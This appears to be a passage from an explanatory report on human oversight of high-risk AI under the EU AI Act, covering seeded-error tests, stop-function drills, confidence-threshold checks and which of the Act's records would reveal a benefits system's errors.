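Review times are just as ambiguous, as the shorter readings of "normal" scans in the German mammography study showed. An official who had a file open for 20 minutes may have reviewed it thoroughly or been on the telephone. Very short times are more informative. Nobody can read a ten-page file in 13 seconds, so a time that short can prove that no review happened.

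Both figures are more useful alongside a seeded-error test. If officials catch 70% of errors when they spend six minutes on a file and 40% when they spend three, the agency has a good reason not to halve the time per file when a backlog builds up.

### Drills for stop functions and checks on thresholds

A person who is good at spotting errors may still be unable to stop the system. The deployer can test this with a drill on a copy of the system, or on the real one when a halt would do no harm. Someone simulates a fault without warning the people on duty, then records each delay between the fault and the system's last action.

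Suppose a company tests an agent that pays one invoice every five seconds. The clerk on duty notices the alarm after 40 seconds, spends three minutes finding a manager who can authorise a stop, and then presses the button. The agent loses access to the bank 60 seconds later. In live use, the agent would have made 56 payments in those 280 seconds. Testing only the button would have revealed just the 60-second delay, which accounts for 12 of the payments. Letting the clerk stop the agent without a manager's approval would have prevented 36 of them.

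The drill should continue through the restart, so that staff can test the manual fallback and the safeguards against double payments described earlier. Article 14 sets no interval for drills. EU rules require trading firms to run yearly tests, and that is a reasonable minimum here, with an extra drill after any change to the software or the staff rota.

Confidence thresholds need regular checks too, because nobody normally reviews the outputs above them. In the earlier example with a threshold of 95%, the system made 12 errors in 800 automated decisions, or 1.5%. If the agency checks a random sample of 200 such decisions each month, it should find about three errors in each sample. It would find eight or more only about 1% of the time if the error rate had not changed, so if it does, it should send more cases to people until it has found the cause. It should also check the threshold after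 a model update, a new application form or a change in the law. A seeded-error test on escalated cases can also measure the reviewers' error rate for use in the threshold formula.

A caseworker who sees one file at a time can't easily notice a gradual change. Gaube and colleagues therefore distinguish real-time oversight of individual outputs from "systemic" oversight, in which someone such as a developer reviews results over days or weeks and can have the system retrained. They also provide a template for recording who does what. When they applied it to a hiring system, they found a risk that responsibility would be diffused between the two official overseers.

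### Which of the Act's records would reveal a failure

Suppose a benefits system misreads overtime for a year, and officials approve the resulting wrong awards for 200 families. The Act provides for several records and checks that might reveal the errors.

| Record or check | Who is responsible | Would it reveal the wrong awards? |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic logs (Article 12) | Provider builds in the logging; provider and deployer keep the logs they control | Only if someone rechecks the files |
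| Technical documentation (Article 11) | Provider, before sale | No, but it may show that nobody tested the oversight |
| Conformity assessment (Article 43) | Provider or an outside body, before sale | No, but it may find a weak design |
| Monitoring after sale (Article 72) | Provider, partly with deployers' data | Yes, if the agency measures errors and passes on the results |
| Serious-incident reports (Article 73) | Usually the provider | Only after someone has noticed the harm |

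Article 12 requires a system to automatically log events that help identify risks and substantial modifications, and that help the provider and deployer monitor the system. According to CEN-CENELEC's draft standard on logging, an authority or provider should be able to reconstruct how the system was functioning. Both concern the software more than the overseer, and Article 12 expressly requires logs to identify human reviewers only for remote biometric identification.

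AESIA recommends that the log also include the official's final decision. An investigator could then see that the system proposed €300 and the official approved it, but would still have to read the payslips to learn that the right amount was €700.

The logs may also have been deleted by then, since the Act's minimum retention period is six months. Where harm is irreversible, the draft standard would require providers to plan for keeping logs until someone can identify the harm.

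The provider must assess its oversight measures in the technical documentation, but it does so before the agency's officials have used the system. AESIA's list of recommended documents includes manuals that describe the forced error mode and the stop mechanism, but no separate report on how overseers performed in a test. A provider that has run such a test should add the results, along with the number of participants, the types of error and the time allowed per file.

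**Conformity assessment.** For most Annex III uses, including benefits, recruitment and credit, the provider assesses its own system. A provider of a biometric system must use an outside body unless it has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications, in which case it can choose between self-assessment and an outside body. AI in products such as medical devices goes through the assessment required by the law for that product, often with an outside body. An outside assessor has less reason to accept weak evidence than a provider that wants to sell its system. But both kinds of assessment take place before the system goes on the market, so neither can show how the agency's officials cope with 600 files.

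**Monitoring after sale.** Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, and to check that it still meets the Act's requirements, including Article 14. This is the most promising way to find the 200 wrong awards, because it continues while officials use the system. But it depends heavily on what deployers report, and the Act does not expressly require them to run seeded-error tests or recheck a sample of approved files. An agency that sends only its override rate would give the provider little useful data.

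A provider must report a serious incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Wrong benefit awards might qualify if they breach obligations that protect fundamental rights, but they can be reported only if someone notices them. Wrong overrides are even less likely to be reported, because when an official replaces a correct award with a wrong one, the AI system has not malfunctioned and the harm may fall outside the definition of a serious incident.

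The coming harmonised standard may make testing more common. DIN's published contents list for the draft on human oversight has a separate heading, "Testing for automation bias", after "Awareness of automation bias". The list gives no pass mark and does not specify who would take the test. The Commission wants these standards to set requirements for products, not for an organisation's staff, so the provider will probably test its own participants, and a benefits agency will still have to find out how well its officials do.
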